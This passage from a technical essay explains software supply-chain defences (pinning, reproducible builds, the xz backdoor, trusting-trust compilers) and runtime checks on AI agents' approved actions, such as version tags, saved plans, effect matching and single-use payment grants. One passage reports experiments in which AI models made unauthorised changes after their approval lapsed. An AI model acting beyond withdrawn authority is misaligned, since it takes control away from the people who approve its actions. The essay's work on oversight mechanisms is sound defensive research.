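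Waiting before each update lowers the chance further. GitHub's *Git security vulnerabilities announced* mentions that Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, now waits three days by default before suggesting a new version. The main tj-actions and Trivy attacks were both discovered in less than three days. But the reviewdog tag moved on 11 March, and a researcher didn't publicly connect it to the tj-actions attack until 16 March.

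One objection to delaying updates is that the delay helps only if other people install the new release first. This is a reasonable worry, because StepSecurity found the tj-actions compromise in the network traffic of a live workflow. Researchers and automated scanners can examine a release without depending on it, but they may miss code that becomes harmful only in a particular victim's project. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) reports a dispute over whether delays or signatures deserve more emphasis. Signatures wouldn't help much against an attacker who controls the release automation. Users who delay updates would still be exposed if their workflow follows an old tag that somebody has just moved.

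### Old pins and security fixes

Pinning also blocks later fixes. A version of `trivy-action` that pinned its helper had been available for eleven months when the attack came, but users who had pinned older commits of the action did not get it and were still exposed. After the tj-actions attack, the maintainers repaired the tags, so workflows that used tags got safe code again without edits, but anyone who had pinned the malicious commit had to change the hash by hand.

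Projects usually automate proposals to update pinned content but leave the decision to a developer. For example, Dependabot opens a pull request containing the new version and, for workflows with a lock file, the new hash. The project's tests run, and a developer compares the versions and accepts or rejects the change. The approved content stays fixed until a developer accepts an update.

The tj-actions project automated the decision as well. It used Renovate, another update tool, and merged its pull requests automatically. According to Unit 42, the attacker made the malicious commit look like Renovate's work and added it to a real Renovate pull request, which the project then merged without anyone examining it. Although the project used pins, automatic merging in effect approved in advance anything that appeared to come from Renovate.

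Reviewing every update slowly is also dangerous, because attackers can study a published fix and then look for projects that haven't installed it. Dependabot separates security updates from routine ones, and proposes a security update when a published advisory lists the installed version as vulnerable. A team can therefore review security updates the same day and let the rest wait. The advisory is good evidence that the old version has a flaw, but it doesn't show that the replacement is harmless, so a developer still has to examine the new code before approving its hash.

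## Reproducible builds: tying what runs to what was reviewed

Suppose the supplier's script installs an ordering program. Programmers write the program as source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into a binary, the file the computer runs. The company's IT department could review the source code and pin the binary by its hash, but the hash wouldn't show that the binary came from that source code. An intruder on the supplier's build machine could have added code during the translation.

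The department could compile the program itself and compare the result with the supplier's binary. This comparison was of little use for most of computing history, because two builds of the same source code often differ even when nobody has tampered with either.

### What makes a build reproducible

According to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can make bit-by-bit identical copies of the specified files. The environment usually includes the versions of the compiler and other tools, and any settings that affect the result. The publisher decides which parts of the environment matter and which files have to match, and those files usually don't include build logs.

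Most differences between honest builds have dull causes:

| What varies | How it changes the binary | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The clock | The program contains the date and time of the build | Use a fixed date, such as that of the last change to the source |
| File order | Two disks list the same files in different orders, so an archive packs them differently | Sort the list first |
| The folder's path | The program records where on the disk the build took place | Build in a standard folder, or leave the path out |
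| Parallel work | Processor cores finish their tasks in a different order each time, or the program records how many cores there were | Combine the results in a fixed order and hide the number of cores |
| The network | The build downloads whatever version of a component is current | Download the components first, check their hashes, then build offline |

Many build tools read the fixed date from a setting called `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`. Developers look for the remaining problems by building a program twice under deliberately different conditions. The tool *debrepro* does this for Debian, a widely used version of Linux, and can shuffle the order in which the disk lists files.

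If two binaries differ by even one digit in a date, their hashes are unrelated, so comparing hashes can't distinguish a harmless date difference from a backdoor. A program called diffoscope unpacks both files and shows where they differ, but a person still has to judge each difference. Once a build is reproducible, any difference is suspicious.

### Counting independent rebuilders

Few users will compile everything they install, so they need other people to do it for them. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* reserves the term "verified reproducible build" for a result that someone has independently reproduced. For a Debian package, the check works like this:

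1. Debian publishes the binary with a `.buildinfo` file that lists the tools and versions used to build it.
2. A rebuilder, run by someone else, installs those versions and builds the package from its source code.
3. If the result matches Debian's binary exactly, the rebuilder signs a statement containing the hash.
4. The user's computer collects these statements and installs the package only if enough trusted rebuilders agree.

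The last step is new. The developer kpcyrd (2025), in *repro-threshold v0.1.0 released*, announced an experimental tool that lets users require confirmation from at least k of the n rebuilders they trust. Suppose an attacker controls f of them. If f is less than k, any binary that passes has at least one honest confirmation. The honest rebuilders can also approve good binaries without the attacker's help as long as

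n − f ≥ k

With k = 3 and n = 5, for example, two corrupt rebuilders can neither approve a bad binary nor block a good one.

If an attacker had an independent 1% chance of controlling each of the five rebuilders, the chance of controlling three or more would be about 1 in 100,000. But rebuilders who share a compiler or a copy of the source code can all be wrong for the same reason. A match from one honest rebuilder proves only that those inputs produce this binary.

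### How many programs rebuild identically?

In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) tested whether builds are reproducible across Nixpkgs, the very large software collection used with the package manager Nix. Nix builds each package in an isolated environment that contains only the components listed in the package's recipe. The researchers took 17 snapshots of the collection from July 2017 to April 2023, ran 709,816 builds in 2024, and compared the results with the binaries the project had originally published.

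More than 99% of the packages still built. Excluding one snapshot from 2020, the share that matched exactly rose from 69% to 91%. In that snapshot, only 6% of Python packages matched because an update to pip, Python's package installer, had changed how it compiled files. By April 2023, 98% did.

Malka and colleagues also searched the mismatched files for four common causes. Build dates, one of the four, appeared in 14.8% of the files, and all four together explained only 19.7%. Maintainers often fixed problems by accident. Of 100 fixes the researchers examined, 93 showed no sign that anyone had been thinking about reproducibility.

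These rates depend on having the old components available. The researchers took each package's source code and components from Nix's own store, which keeps them indefinitely. Nanni, Malka and colleagues had less success with F-Droid, a collection of Android apps, according to Reproducible Builds (2026). They tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had previously confirmed as reproducible. Only 83% still built, and most of the failures were due to missing components. Of the versions that built, 94% matched, or about 78% of the total. A company that wants to check a program years later should therefore save everything that went into it.

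Debian has the most recent large-scale figures. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, reported that in Debian's next version, 98.3% of packages that run on any type of processor were reproducible, as were 97.2% of those built for the processors in most PCs. The rate for security updates to the current version was lower, at about 83%, although only 17 source packages failed in the first group and 15 in the second. Users are in the greatest hurry to install security updates, so a rule that rejected every unconfirmed package would be hardest to follow for these updates.

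Since May 2026, Debian's software has blocked new packages that can't be reproduced from entering "testing", the staging area for the next version (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). It also blocks updates to packages that used to be reproducible and no longer are. In a follow-up message, Gevers (2026) allowed maintainers to request exceptions. Older packages that have never been reproducible can stay for now.

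Python packages downloaded from PyPI, the public Python registry, are much harder to check. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) studied 12,180 popular releases with two automatic rebuilding tools, and only 15.4% of one tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of the other's matched. A likely obstacle is that PyPI's packages come from thousands of developers' machines, whose exact set-up a rebuilder has to guess. The language can't be the main obstacle, since 98% of Python packages in Nixpkgs matched.

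Dietrich and White's tool ignores differences that its rules classify as harmless. Where the source code was equivalent, it accepted 60.2% of one tool's rebuilds and 78.9% of the other's. This lets users check many more packages, but they also have to trust the rules. An attacker who knows which differences the tool ignores can try to hide a malicious change among them.

### The xz backdoor

Rebuilding doesn't protect against the kind of attack discovered in 2024 in xz, a program Linux systems use to compress files. Over about three years, someone using the name Jia Tan did useful work on xz and became one of its maintainers, then hid a backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. On the targeted systems, the backdoor would have let the attacker run commands through ssh, the standard program for remote logins. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) described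 finding it after noticing that ssh logins had slowed, from about 0.3 to 0.8 seconds in one comparison.

Like many projects, xz published its source code both in a public repository and as a release archive, which a maintainer packages for each version. Most of the backdoor was in the repository, disguised as damaged test files. The lines that extracted it and added it to the program during the build were only in the release archive, so anyone who read just the repository would have missed them. Many Linux distributions built xz from the archive.

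| Check | Would it have exposed the backdoor? |
|---|---|
| Checking the archive's hash or signature | No, because Jia Tan made and signed the archive |
| Rebuilding from the archive and comparing binaries | No, because both builds would contain the backdoor |
| Comparing the archive's files with the repository | Possibly, but legitimate archives also differ from their repositories |
| Making the archive again from the repository by a fixed recipe | Yes, if the project's archives normally match |
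| Building once from each source and comparing binaries | Yes, if the backdoor activates during the build |

Ordinary rebuilding would have failed because the official build and the rebuild both start from the same bad archive, according to a 2024 message on a GNU mailing list. The third check is difficult because maintainers often add manuals and ready-made set-up scripts to the archive to save users work. Finding the right version in the repository can also be difficult. In a study that Reproducible Builds also summarised, Li, Jiang and colleagues found that version tags were an adequate guide for about 85% of 2,984 popular Python packages.

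With the fourth check, nobody has to judge those differences, because the recipe also produces the extra files. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) recommends this approach so that people can spend their time reviewing the repository. The database project PostgreSQL already makes its archives this way, but each project has to adopt the approach.

Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, tried the last check, which a distribution can carry out without the maintainers' help. At first the two binaries were identical, because the backdoor activated only in builds for certain kinds of Linux and Malka was using a different one. After Malka set a variable that the backdoor looked for, the binary from the archive was 258 kilobytes instead of 210 and contained an extra function known to belong to the backdoor. Malka knew which variable to set, but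 a distribution that the attacker had targeted would have seen the difference without setting it.

Developers disagreed about how much it would help to force attackers to put everything in the public repository. kpcyrd thought it would help because everybody could then see the malicious code. Adrian, in *New supply-chain security tool*, replied with the altered file from the xz archive and asked whether readers could find the malicious part without being told where it was. Adrian has a point, since the disguised test files were already public and nobody had objected to them. But a public repository at least gives reviewers the same code that the distributions build.

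### A compiler that hides its own changes

The compiler could be malicious even with clean source code and five independent rebuilders. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed how such a compiler could leave no trace in any source code. The attack works because people often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so they need the old compiler to build the new one.

1. Thompson changed the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this.
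2. Thompson added a second change. Whenever the compiler compiled a new copy of itself, it inserted both changes into the copy.
3. Thompson compiled this source once, installed the resulting compiler, and deleted both changes from the source.

The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean. But the installed compiler still adds the secret password to the login program, and it passes both changes on to every compiler built with it. If all five rebuilders use an infected compiler, they will produce the same infected binary and confirm it.

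*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) describes a test of a suspect compiler, A, that uses a second compiler, T, written by other people. S is A's published source code, and compile(S, T) is the binary that T produces from S.

1. Compile S with A and check that the result is identical to A. This shows that the build is reproducible, but an infected compiler would pass too.
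2. Compile S with T to get B₁ = compile(S, T).
3. Compile S again, this time with B₁, to get B₂ = compile(S, B₁).
4. Compare B₂ with A.

B₁ won't be identical to A, because T translates source code in its own way. But if S really is A's source code, B₁ and A are two translations of the same program, so they must behave the same way. Given the same input, S, they must produce the same output:

B₂ = compile(S, B₁) = compile(S, A) = A

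A never runs in steps 2 and 3, so it can't insert anything into B₂. If A contains hidden code, it will differ from B₂.

T doesn't have to be completely trustworthy. It may even contain its own backdoor, as long as that backdoor doesn't affect this test in the same way as A's. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to infect two unrelated compilers with matching code, which is even harder if T is much older than A or runs on different hardware. Wheeler demonstrated the method on the small compiler tcc, using the much larger gcc as T.

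The test requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input, so it depends on removing dates and other variation first. It also covers only one version of the compiler. An attacker could put malicious code in the source of one release, use that release to infect the next, and then remove the code from the source, so Wheeler recommends repeating the test for every release.

Another approach is to start with almost no compiler. Developers of Guix, a package manager similar to Nix, start from a 357-byte program that people can check by hand. They use it to build a slightly more capable program, and continue until they have a modern compiler.

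### Signed build records

A publisher can also have its build service sign a record of each build. SLSA, an industry framework for protecting software production, calls this record provenance. The record identifies the source code, the build process and the hash of the resulting file. If the ordering program came with such a record, the IT department could check that it identified the version the department had reviewed.

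The department would then be relying on the build service to record its source accurately. An intruder who controls the service can build a malicious program and sign a record that names the clean source. If the build is reproducible, other people can rebuild the program from that source and see that the result doesn't match. Even an accurate record may not help, since a build service that compiled xz from the bad archive could have correctly recorded which archive it used.

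Signed records work even for programs that nobody can yet rebuild identically, including most of the PyPI releases that Dietrich and White tested. They also help rebuilders, who need to know which source and tools to use. The Apache Software Foundation combines the two approaches by requiring reproducible builds from projects that want an automated service to build and sign their releases.

### Can anyone rebuild an agent's run?

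Much of what an agent uses is ordinary software. Agents often work inside a container image, and Levsen lists reproducible Debian images among what already exists. A company could publish the recipe for its agent's environment and have someone else rebuild it. An image without such a recipe is harder to check because, as Reproducible Builds' *Formal definition* points out, there is no standard way to trace it to its source code.

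A reader can't rebuild a live web page, because the shop's server produces it from its own code and database, and perhaps from the visitor's location and the time of day. Five people could fetch the page at once and compare copies, much as rebuilders compare hashes. This might expose a server that sends different visitors different scripts, as Lavi's did, but even if the copies match at 9:00, the server could send the agent something different at 9:20.

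A language model's output is often not repeatable either, even if its operator turns off the random choice of words. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can matter. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server that handles many requests together may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is handling. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then change too. An operator who controls the model, software and hardware can prevent this, though the model usually runs more slowly as a result. A customer of a commercial service often can't.

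An approval that covers text the model has already written doesn't depend on the model producing the same text again. If the office agent writes a script to update the order database, the software can pin that script as it would pin one from the supplier, instead of having the model write it again at 9:20.

Software can also record a whole run, including every model output and tool result, and replay it later. This helps an investigator find out why the agent ordered 40 units. But the replay uses the recorded price, so it can't show what the agent would have done at a different price.

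A program that anyone can rebuild may still be harmful. Levsen points out that insecure software stays insecure however many people reproduce it. An exact rebuild of `postmark-mcp` 1.0.16 would still copy every email to the developer.

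## Conditions checked at the moment of execution

Hashes and reproducible builds can fix which program the agent runs, but not the price of a part or the status of an order, which the shop and the manager's colleagues need to be able to change. An approval can account for such facts by including execution conditions, statements about the external state that must be true when the agent acts. If any condition is false, the software refuses the action.

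Let Q(s) mean that every condition holds in state s. For a guarantee, the action then has to stay within its permitted effect only in the states that pass the test, not in every state that could occur at 9:20:

Q(s) ⇒ E(c, s) ⊆ Perm(c)

This works only if the software tests Q in the same state in which it carries out c. Databases have long had ways to ensure this, but someone still has to choose the conditions.

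### Updates that fail if the record has changed

Compare-and-swap is a processor instruction that combines a check with a write. A program supplies a memory location, an expected value and a new value. The processor writes the new value only if the location still holds the expected one, and nothing else can change the location's contents between the comparison and the write.

Optimistic concurrency control applies the same idea to whole records. A program reads records without locking them and notes their version numbers. When it writes, the database checks that those versions are still current and makes the change in the same step. If a version is out of date, the program has to start again. The method is called optimistic because it assumes conflicts will be rare. Locking the records from the start would instead keep colleagues from editing an order while the manager was at lunch. Lyu,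 Ren and colleagues (2026) add in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* that an agent may reason across several databases and services, so locking one database's records wouldn't be enough.

On the web, a server can label each version of a record with a tag called an ETag. A program that wants to change the record sends the tag back in a header called If-Match, and the server makes the change only if the tag is still current. In the office, a refused update would look like this:

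| Time | Request | Server's response |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The agent reads the order | Status "open", tag "v7" |
| 9:10 | A colleague cancels the order | Saves the change; the tag is now "v8" |
| 9:20 | The agent asks to mark the order as paid, with `If-Match: "v7"` | Changes nothing and returns error 412, "Precondition Failed" |
| 9:21 | The agent reads the order again | Status "cancelled", tag "v8" |

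The agent's software has to store "v7" with the manager's approval. If the agent read the order again at 9:20 and sent "v8", the server would accept the update, even though the manager had approved the update when the order was still open.

The check also works only if the server can be trusted, since the server both issues the tags and enforces the condition. The company can rely on its own order database to do both. A hostile shop could raise its price and keep the old tag, or ignore the header.

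### Terraform's saved plans

Engineers who manage cloud servers with Terraform deal with this problem every day. The command `terraform plan` reads the current state of the servers, compares it with the configuration the engineer wants, and lists the changes needed. The engineer can save this plan to a file, review it, and apply it later. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that Terraform applies a saved plan without asking for confirmation, because it treats passing the file to the command as approval.

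Terraform keeps a record of what it manages and saves a new snapshot whenever that record changes. Each snapshot has a serial number, which increases with each new snapshot, and a "lineage" that identifies the series it belongs to. According to a reply to kansberry in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a saved plan contains both values, and Terraform refuses to apply the plan unless they exactly match those of the latest snapshot. For example, if an engineer makes a plan from snapshot 41 and a colleague's changes then produce snapshot 42, Terraform rejects the plan as stale.

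This check is sometimes too strict, because any new snapshot makes the plan stale, even one that concerns a server the plan doesn't touch. It can also miss changes, because the serial number tracks only Terraform's own record. Altering a server through the cloud provider's website doesn't create a new snapshot, so the serial numbers still match, though Terraform may run into an error later if the server is gone. HashiCorp recommends that people who turn off confirmation make sure nobody can change the infrastructure outside Terraform, and this is sensible advice for saved plans too.

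Planning can also miss outside changes. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* warns that the `-refresh=false` option makes Terraform ignore them, so the plan may be incomplete or wrong. According to IBM, newer versions of Terraform mention outside changes in the plan only if they relate to something Terraform proposes to modify.

Even an up-to-date plan can have missing values. In a HashiCorp tutorial, the plan creates a random name and shows its length and separator, but lists the name itself as "(known after apply)". Not knowing the name is harmless there, but a missing value would matter more if a later step used it, for instance as an address that a firewall should let through.

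If the plan does show a value, Terraform can detect that the value has changed. In the GitHub bug report *Terraform reports an "inconsistent final plan" if a templatefile changes*, Terraform stopped with that error because a file used by the configuration had changed between planning and applying. The user who filed the report wanted a way around the error, but someone who had approved the old contents would probably want Terraform to stop. This check doesn't cover content that a new server fetches for itself, such as a program that its start-up script downloads.

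### Has the decision changed, or only the record?

Version numbers show that a record has changed, but not whether the change matters. Lyu and colleagues give the example of an agent that proposes an £80 refund for a defective item, at a time when its refund limit is £100. While the refund waits for approval, any of these changes would produce a new version:

| Change | Is the refund still justified? | Response |
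|---|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Yes | Update the name and continue |
| The limit falls to £90 | Yes | Continue |
| A correction shows the item wasn't defective | No | Reconsider the task |
| The limit falls to £50 | No | Block the refund |
| Another worker issues the refund | No | Block the refund |

One system records the conditions that justify a refund and rechecks only those that a change could affect. In a test with 15 kinds of change, it responded correctly every time, while a rule that replanned after any new version replanned needlessly for every harmless change. The researchers wrote both the conditions and the correct answers, so the test shows only that the software follows its rules. Repeating the 15 cases 210,000 times added no new situations.

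Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, apply a similar idea to business decisions that may wait days to be carried out. In their example, an AI agent at an insurance company can approve claims below $5,000 without a senior reviewer, and it approves one for $4,800. Before the company pays, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200.

Their controller stores the value and version of every input to the decision. For the claim, these inputs include the amount, the $5,000 threshold, the agent's authority, the evidence and the policy in force. The controller also issues an allowance, separate from the approval, that permits the payment. When the new estimate arrives, the controller finds the amount among the stored inputs, cancels the allowance and sends the claim to a senior reviewer. The approval stays on file as a decision that was valid when the agent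 made it. The payment software checks for a current allowance immediately before each payment, and it has to prevent new events from entering the record between that check and the payment.

Bhadane and colleagues tested the controller on 42 scripted cases, 15 of which included an approval that a later event invalidated. The controller detected all 15 invalidations and stopped 14 of the actions. The remaining action had started while its approval was still valid, and the company had to compensate for it. The comparison system detected none, because they had designed it to decide once and never check again.

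That is a weak comparison, as they acknowledge. A simple rule applied at payment, such as refusing any claim of $5,000 or more without senior approval, would also have stopped the $7,200 claim. The stored inputs matter more if the estimate rises to $4,900. The simple rule would allow that payment, although nobody had approved $4,900, while the controller would require a new decision. Some companies would want that, and others would consider it a waste of time. In the test, the controller sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, compared with 5 for the other system.

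### Comparing the result with the approval

The Git hook that added scratch notes to Claude Code's commits would have passed most of these checks, because nobody had listed it as a condition. *Beyond Approved Actions*, the source of the example about invoice 4711 and the blocked vendor, describes a system called EffectMatch that also examines the action's result. The approver states in advance which lasting changes the action should make. For the invoice, the approved outcome is

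A = {status of invoice 4711: pending → paid}

EffectMatch then uses a database transaction, a group of changes that the database either saves together or discards together:

1. It checks that the approval applies to the current state and marks it as used, so that nobody can use it twice.
2. It looks for every route by which the command could make a lasting change. If it can neither monitor nor block one of them, it refuses to start.
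3. It runs the command inside a transaction and holds the transaction open. The command reports success.
4. It lists the changes waiting in the transaction. This database has a trigger, a small program that runs automatically after certain updates, and the trigger has added a notification. The actual outcome, E, therefore contains the change to the invoice and a new notification.
5. It compares E with A. They differ, so it cancels the transaction. The invoice is still pending and the notification is gone.
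6. It saves a record of the rejection, which keeps later steps from treating the invoice as paid.

During steps 3 to 5, EffectMatch locks the tables it monitors, so other programs can't change the data between the comparison and the final decision.

EffectMatch puts each outcome into one of three classes. An outcome is exact if the list of changes is complete and equals A, and diverged if the list is complete but different. If EffectMatch can't establish that the list is complete, the outcome is indeterminate. Later steps may run only after an exact outcome.

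This is stricter than requiring E to stay within a permitted set, because an action that does too little also fails. The approver therefore has to know which effects an action normally has. If the company always sends a notification when it pays an invoice, EffectMatch will reject every legitimate payment until someone adds the notification to A.

The researchers tested EffectMatch on 206 simulated tasks in shopping, customer support and travel. They ran each task three times normally, three times with a write left out and three times with a write repeated.

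| | Ordinary execution | Discard the changes if a tool reports an error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results in 618 normal runs | 618 | 597 | 618 |
| Wrong results saved in 618 runs with a missing write | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| Wrong results saved in 618 runs with a repeated write | 138 | 138 | 0 |

Some faults didn't change the final result, so even ordinary execution often ended correctly. Error messages are a poor guide to whether a result is correct. The method in the middle column, which relied on them, missed many wrong results, and it discarded some correct ones because an agent had hit an error and then recovered.

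For these 206 tasks, A was the saved result of an earlier correct run. An approver wouldn't normally have that, so the figures measure how well EffectMatch enforces a correct approval, not how easily someone could write one. The paper therefore also tests 12 of the tasks with A worked out by hand from the customer's request and the starting data. Introducing four kinds of fault into each task gave 48 combinations. In 39 of them the result was wrong, and EffectMatch rejected it every time. In the other nine, repeating a write didn't change the result, and EffectMatch accepted it.

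The comparison adds only about a millisecond to a typical task. The effort is in specifying each approved outcome and monitoring every route to a lasting change. The researchers did this for three tasks in a separate set of 21 database tasks. Most of the other 18 needed features that the prototype lacked.

### When someone withdraws the approval

An approval can itself change before the agent acts. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested this with a ticket system and a separate approval service. The ticket stayed the same, but in some runs the approver withdrew permission to change it before the agent did so. If-Match let through all 30 of these unauthorized changes because it checked only the ticket's version. Rereading the approval just before the write stopped the 15 changes where the approver had already withdrawn permission, but not the 15 where the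 approver withdrew it after the reread.

Agents can't be relied on to notice a withdrawal. In another experiment, Santos-Grueiro prompted each model to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. One of these lapsed during the task. Without a notice of the lapse, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run and Sonnet 5.5 in none. When the models could instead look up the status with a tool, GPT-5.6 Sol usually did so and made only two unauthorised changes, but Sonnet 5.5 still made 22.

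The service that makes the change therefore has to check the approval too, and it has to check that a single approval meets every condition. Suppose someone approves a change to version 7 of a ticket, and the ticket then moves to version 8. A second person approves the change for version 8 and later withdraws that approval. The first approval is still active and the second names the current version, so software that looked for an active approval and a matching version separately would find both, although no active approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro found this fault only in constructed cases. But it is an easy mistake to make when software checks one fact at a time, and vendors used checks of that kind to fix most of the 17 approval flaws that Santos-Grueiro collected from Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code.

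Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, propose issuing a single-use grant for one exact action. In their example, a company lets an agent transfer up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, to a recipient called Alice, and the agent proposes to send 7,500. The software checks the company's policies, the account balance, the list of permitted recipients and the required approvals. If these checks pass, it issues a grant for this transfer alone, so changing the recipient to Bob makes the grant useless.

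When the agent uses the grant, the software rechecks all the conditions, makes the transfer and marks the grant as used, in a single step. A grant can also expire, or someone can revoke it. In each of 100 trials, 32 requests to use the same grant arrived at once, and exactly one succeeded. Wu and colleagues work for a security company. Their prototype kept the grants in memory and made only test transfers.

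Their conditions are also strict. The grant works only if the recorded evidence and context are identical to what the software checked earlier. In the example, the context includes the version number of the account's ledger, so a small, unrelated payment would change the version and invalidate the grant, even if the account still held plenty of money. Lyu and colleagues' system would instead test whether the balance was still sufficient.

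Checking an approval and making a change in a single step is also hard when one service holds the approval and another holds the data to be changed. In a test by Lyu and colleagues, the refund limit changed after the check but the order didn't, and a condition on the order's version alone let the refund through in all 100 repetitions. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service issues a reservation, which the ticket service uses up in the same step as the change. But the reservation stays valid until it expires, so if it lasts ten seconds, withdrawing the approval during that time may not stop the change.

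### Conditions that nobody listed

Lyu and colleagues also tested their system without the link between an important fact and the refund that depends on it. When they removed this link in 1%, 5% and 10% of trials, the system released 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of unsafe refunds, so nearly every removal led to a mistake. Treating everything the agent read as relevant is safer, but it doesn't help with a fact the agent never read.

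Comparing results catches some surprises that a list of conditions would miss, including the unexpected notification, but not changes in the reasons for an action. If the supplier goes bankrupt at 9:10, paying its invoice at 9:20 still makes exactly the approved changes to the database.

A hostile seller can look for gaps like this. If the only condition is that 40 units cost at most $600, the seller can keep the price at $14 per unit and replace the new part with a used one.

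### Values that change and change back

Suppose an order is unpaid at 9:00, a colleague pays it at 9:05, and the bank returns the payment at 9:15, so the order is unpaid again at 9:20. A condition that the order be unpaid would pass, but a condition that its version number be unchanged would fail because the record has changed twice. Bhadane and colleagues' controller would also refuse, because restoring an old value never makes an allowance valid again.

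Refusing makes sense here, because the manager would probably want to know why the bank returned the payment. But most buyers wouldn't care if a price rose from $14 to $16 and then fell back to $14. The approver therefore has to decide whether the condition applies to the current value or to everything that has happened since the approval. EffectMatch offers a similar choice between comparing every write and comparing only the net difference. Two writes that cancel each other out count as changes only when it compares every write.

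### Payments that can't be held or undone

EffectMatch could cancel the notification because the database hadn't saved it yet. Many remote services can't hold a change before saving it, and once they accept a payment, the money has gone. With such a service, the software can check the conditions and finalize the exact request before sending it, but it can examine the result only afterwards. When a remote service made an extra change in a test, EffectMatch detected it in all 20 runs and stopped the next step, but the change remained. A refund might repair the damage, but it's a new action and needs its own approval.

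The reply to a payment request can also get lost, so the agent doesn't know whether the payment went through. If the agent sends the request again, it may pay twice, as ordinary execution did in all 20 runs of another test. EffectMatch instead classed the outcome as indeterminate and stopped.

Some services accept an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when a program repeats a request. The service recognises the label and doesn't pay again. Without a key, someone has to check with the service what happened. Stopping is safe but can be inconvenient. In 90 of EffectMatch's recovery runs, for example, the next step had to wait because the system had saved the correct result but shut down before recording its success.

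### When the state keeps changing

Frequent changes can make a strict condition almost impossible to meet. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, 16 workers tried to update the same ticket at once. One succeeded, and the other 15 failed because the first update changed the version. Software can reread the ticket and retry within a second, but the delay is much longer if a person must approve each new attempt.

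Suppose changes that would break a condition arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per minute, and t minutes pass between approval and action. The probability that the condition still holds is

e^(−λt)

so the agent needs e^(λt) approvals on average. In the office, t is 20 minutes. If the order record changes every ten minutes on average, an approval has about a 14% chance of surviving, and the manager would have to approve the purchase about seven times. If it changes every minute, the chance is about two in a billion. A hostile shop could use this to block a purchase indefinitely by making some small change every few seconds, though it wouldn't get any money that way.

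The manager can approve faster, or ask the shop to hold its price for half an hour. It also helps to choose a condition that ordinary changes don't break, such as the office plan's $600 limit.

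## Approving limits instead of exact values

In the purchase step of the office plan, the manager approved exactly 40 units and a total of at most $600. The $600 is an approved limit, which is a bound the approver accepts in place of an exact value.

If the manager had approved a payment of exactly $560 for 40 units at $14 each, a price rise to $14.10 would have stopped the order until the manager approved it again. Under the limit, the agent can pay anything up to $15 a unit. That permits 60,000 different payments, from one cent to $600, instead of one. Someone other than the manager, such as the supplier, then determines which of them the company makes.

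### Codes tied to one amount and one payee

European payment rules rely on exact values. Banks usually have to check the identity of someone who pays online, and the European Banking Authority explains that this check must also link the payment to a specific amount and payee. The regulation, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), calls this dynamic linking. Article 5, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, has four requirements:

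1. The payer sees the amount and the payee.
2. The payment system generates an authentication code specific to both.
3. The bank accepts the code only for the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
4. Any change to the amount or the payee makes the code invalid.

The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology, so banks can use one-time passwords or digital signatures, for example.

Suppose the manager uses a phone to approve a payment of €560 to the supplier, and malicious software on the office computer then changes the payee. The code no longer matches the order, so the bank refuses the payment. If the software had changed the payee before the phone displayed it, the code would match, and the manager would have to notice the wrong name to stop the payment.

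The rule is looser for a batch of payments, such as a company's monthly salaries. The code must be specific to the total amount and to the payees. On that wording, moving €500 from one employee's salary to another's would leave the code valid, since neither the total nor the list of payees changes. Someone who submitted a question to the European Banking Authority noted that a batch might contain thousands of accounts.

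Dynamic linking also doesn't cover what the money buys, so it wouldn't stop the supplier from sending used parts.

### What a user signs in Google's payment protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, covers the goods as well as the money and supports both exact values and limits. In April 2026 Google donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. According to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*, a FIDO working group will draw on AP2 and a similar framework from Mastercard.

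Mandates are AP2's signed authorisations. A checkout mandate shows the shop what the agent may buy. A payment mandate shows the companies handling the payment how much the agent may spend and with whom. What the user signs depends on whether they are present when the agent buys.

If the user is present, the shop first signs the finished basket, including its price. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does not allow a language model to control the screen that shows the user the purchase. The user then approves two "closed" mandates, one for the checkout and one for the payment. Both contain the hash of the shop's signed basket, so neither is valid for a different basket.

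If the user will be absent when the agent shops, there is no finished basket to approve, so the user signs "open" mandates, which contain constraints and identify the agent's cryptographic key. When the agent finds a suitable basket, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones. The shop and the payment companies use ordinary code to check that the purchase meets the user's constraints.

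AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines constraints that would suit a monthly version of the office order:

| Constraint | What the manager might sign |
|---|---|
| Allowed merchants and payees | Only the usual supplier |
| Line items | 40 units of this part, or of one listed substitute |
| Amount range | At most $600 for each order |
| Recurrence | Once a month, at most 12 times |
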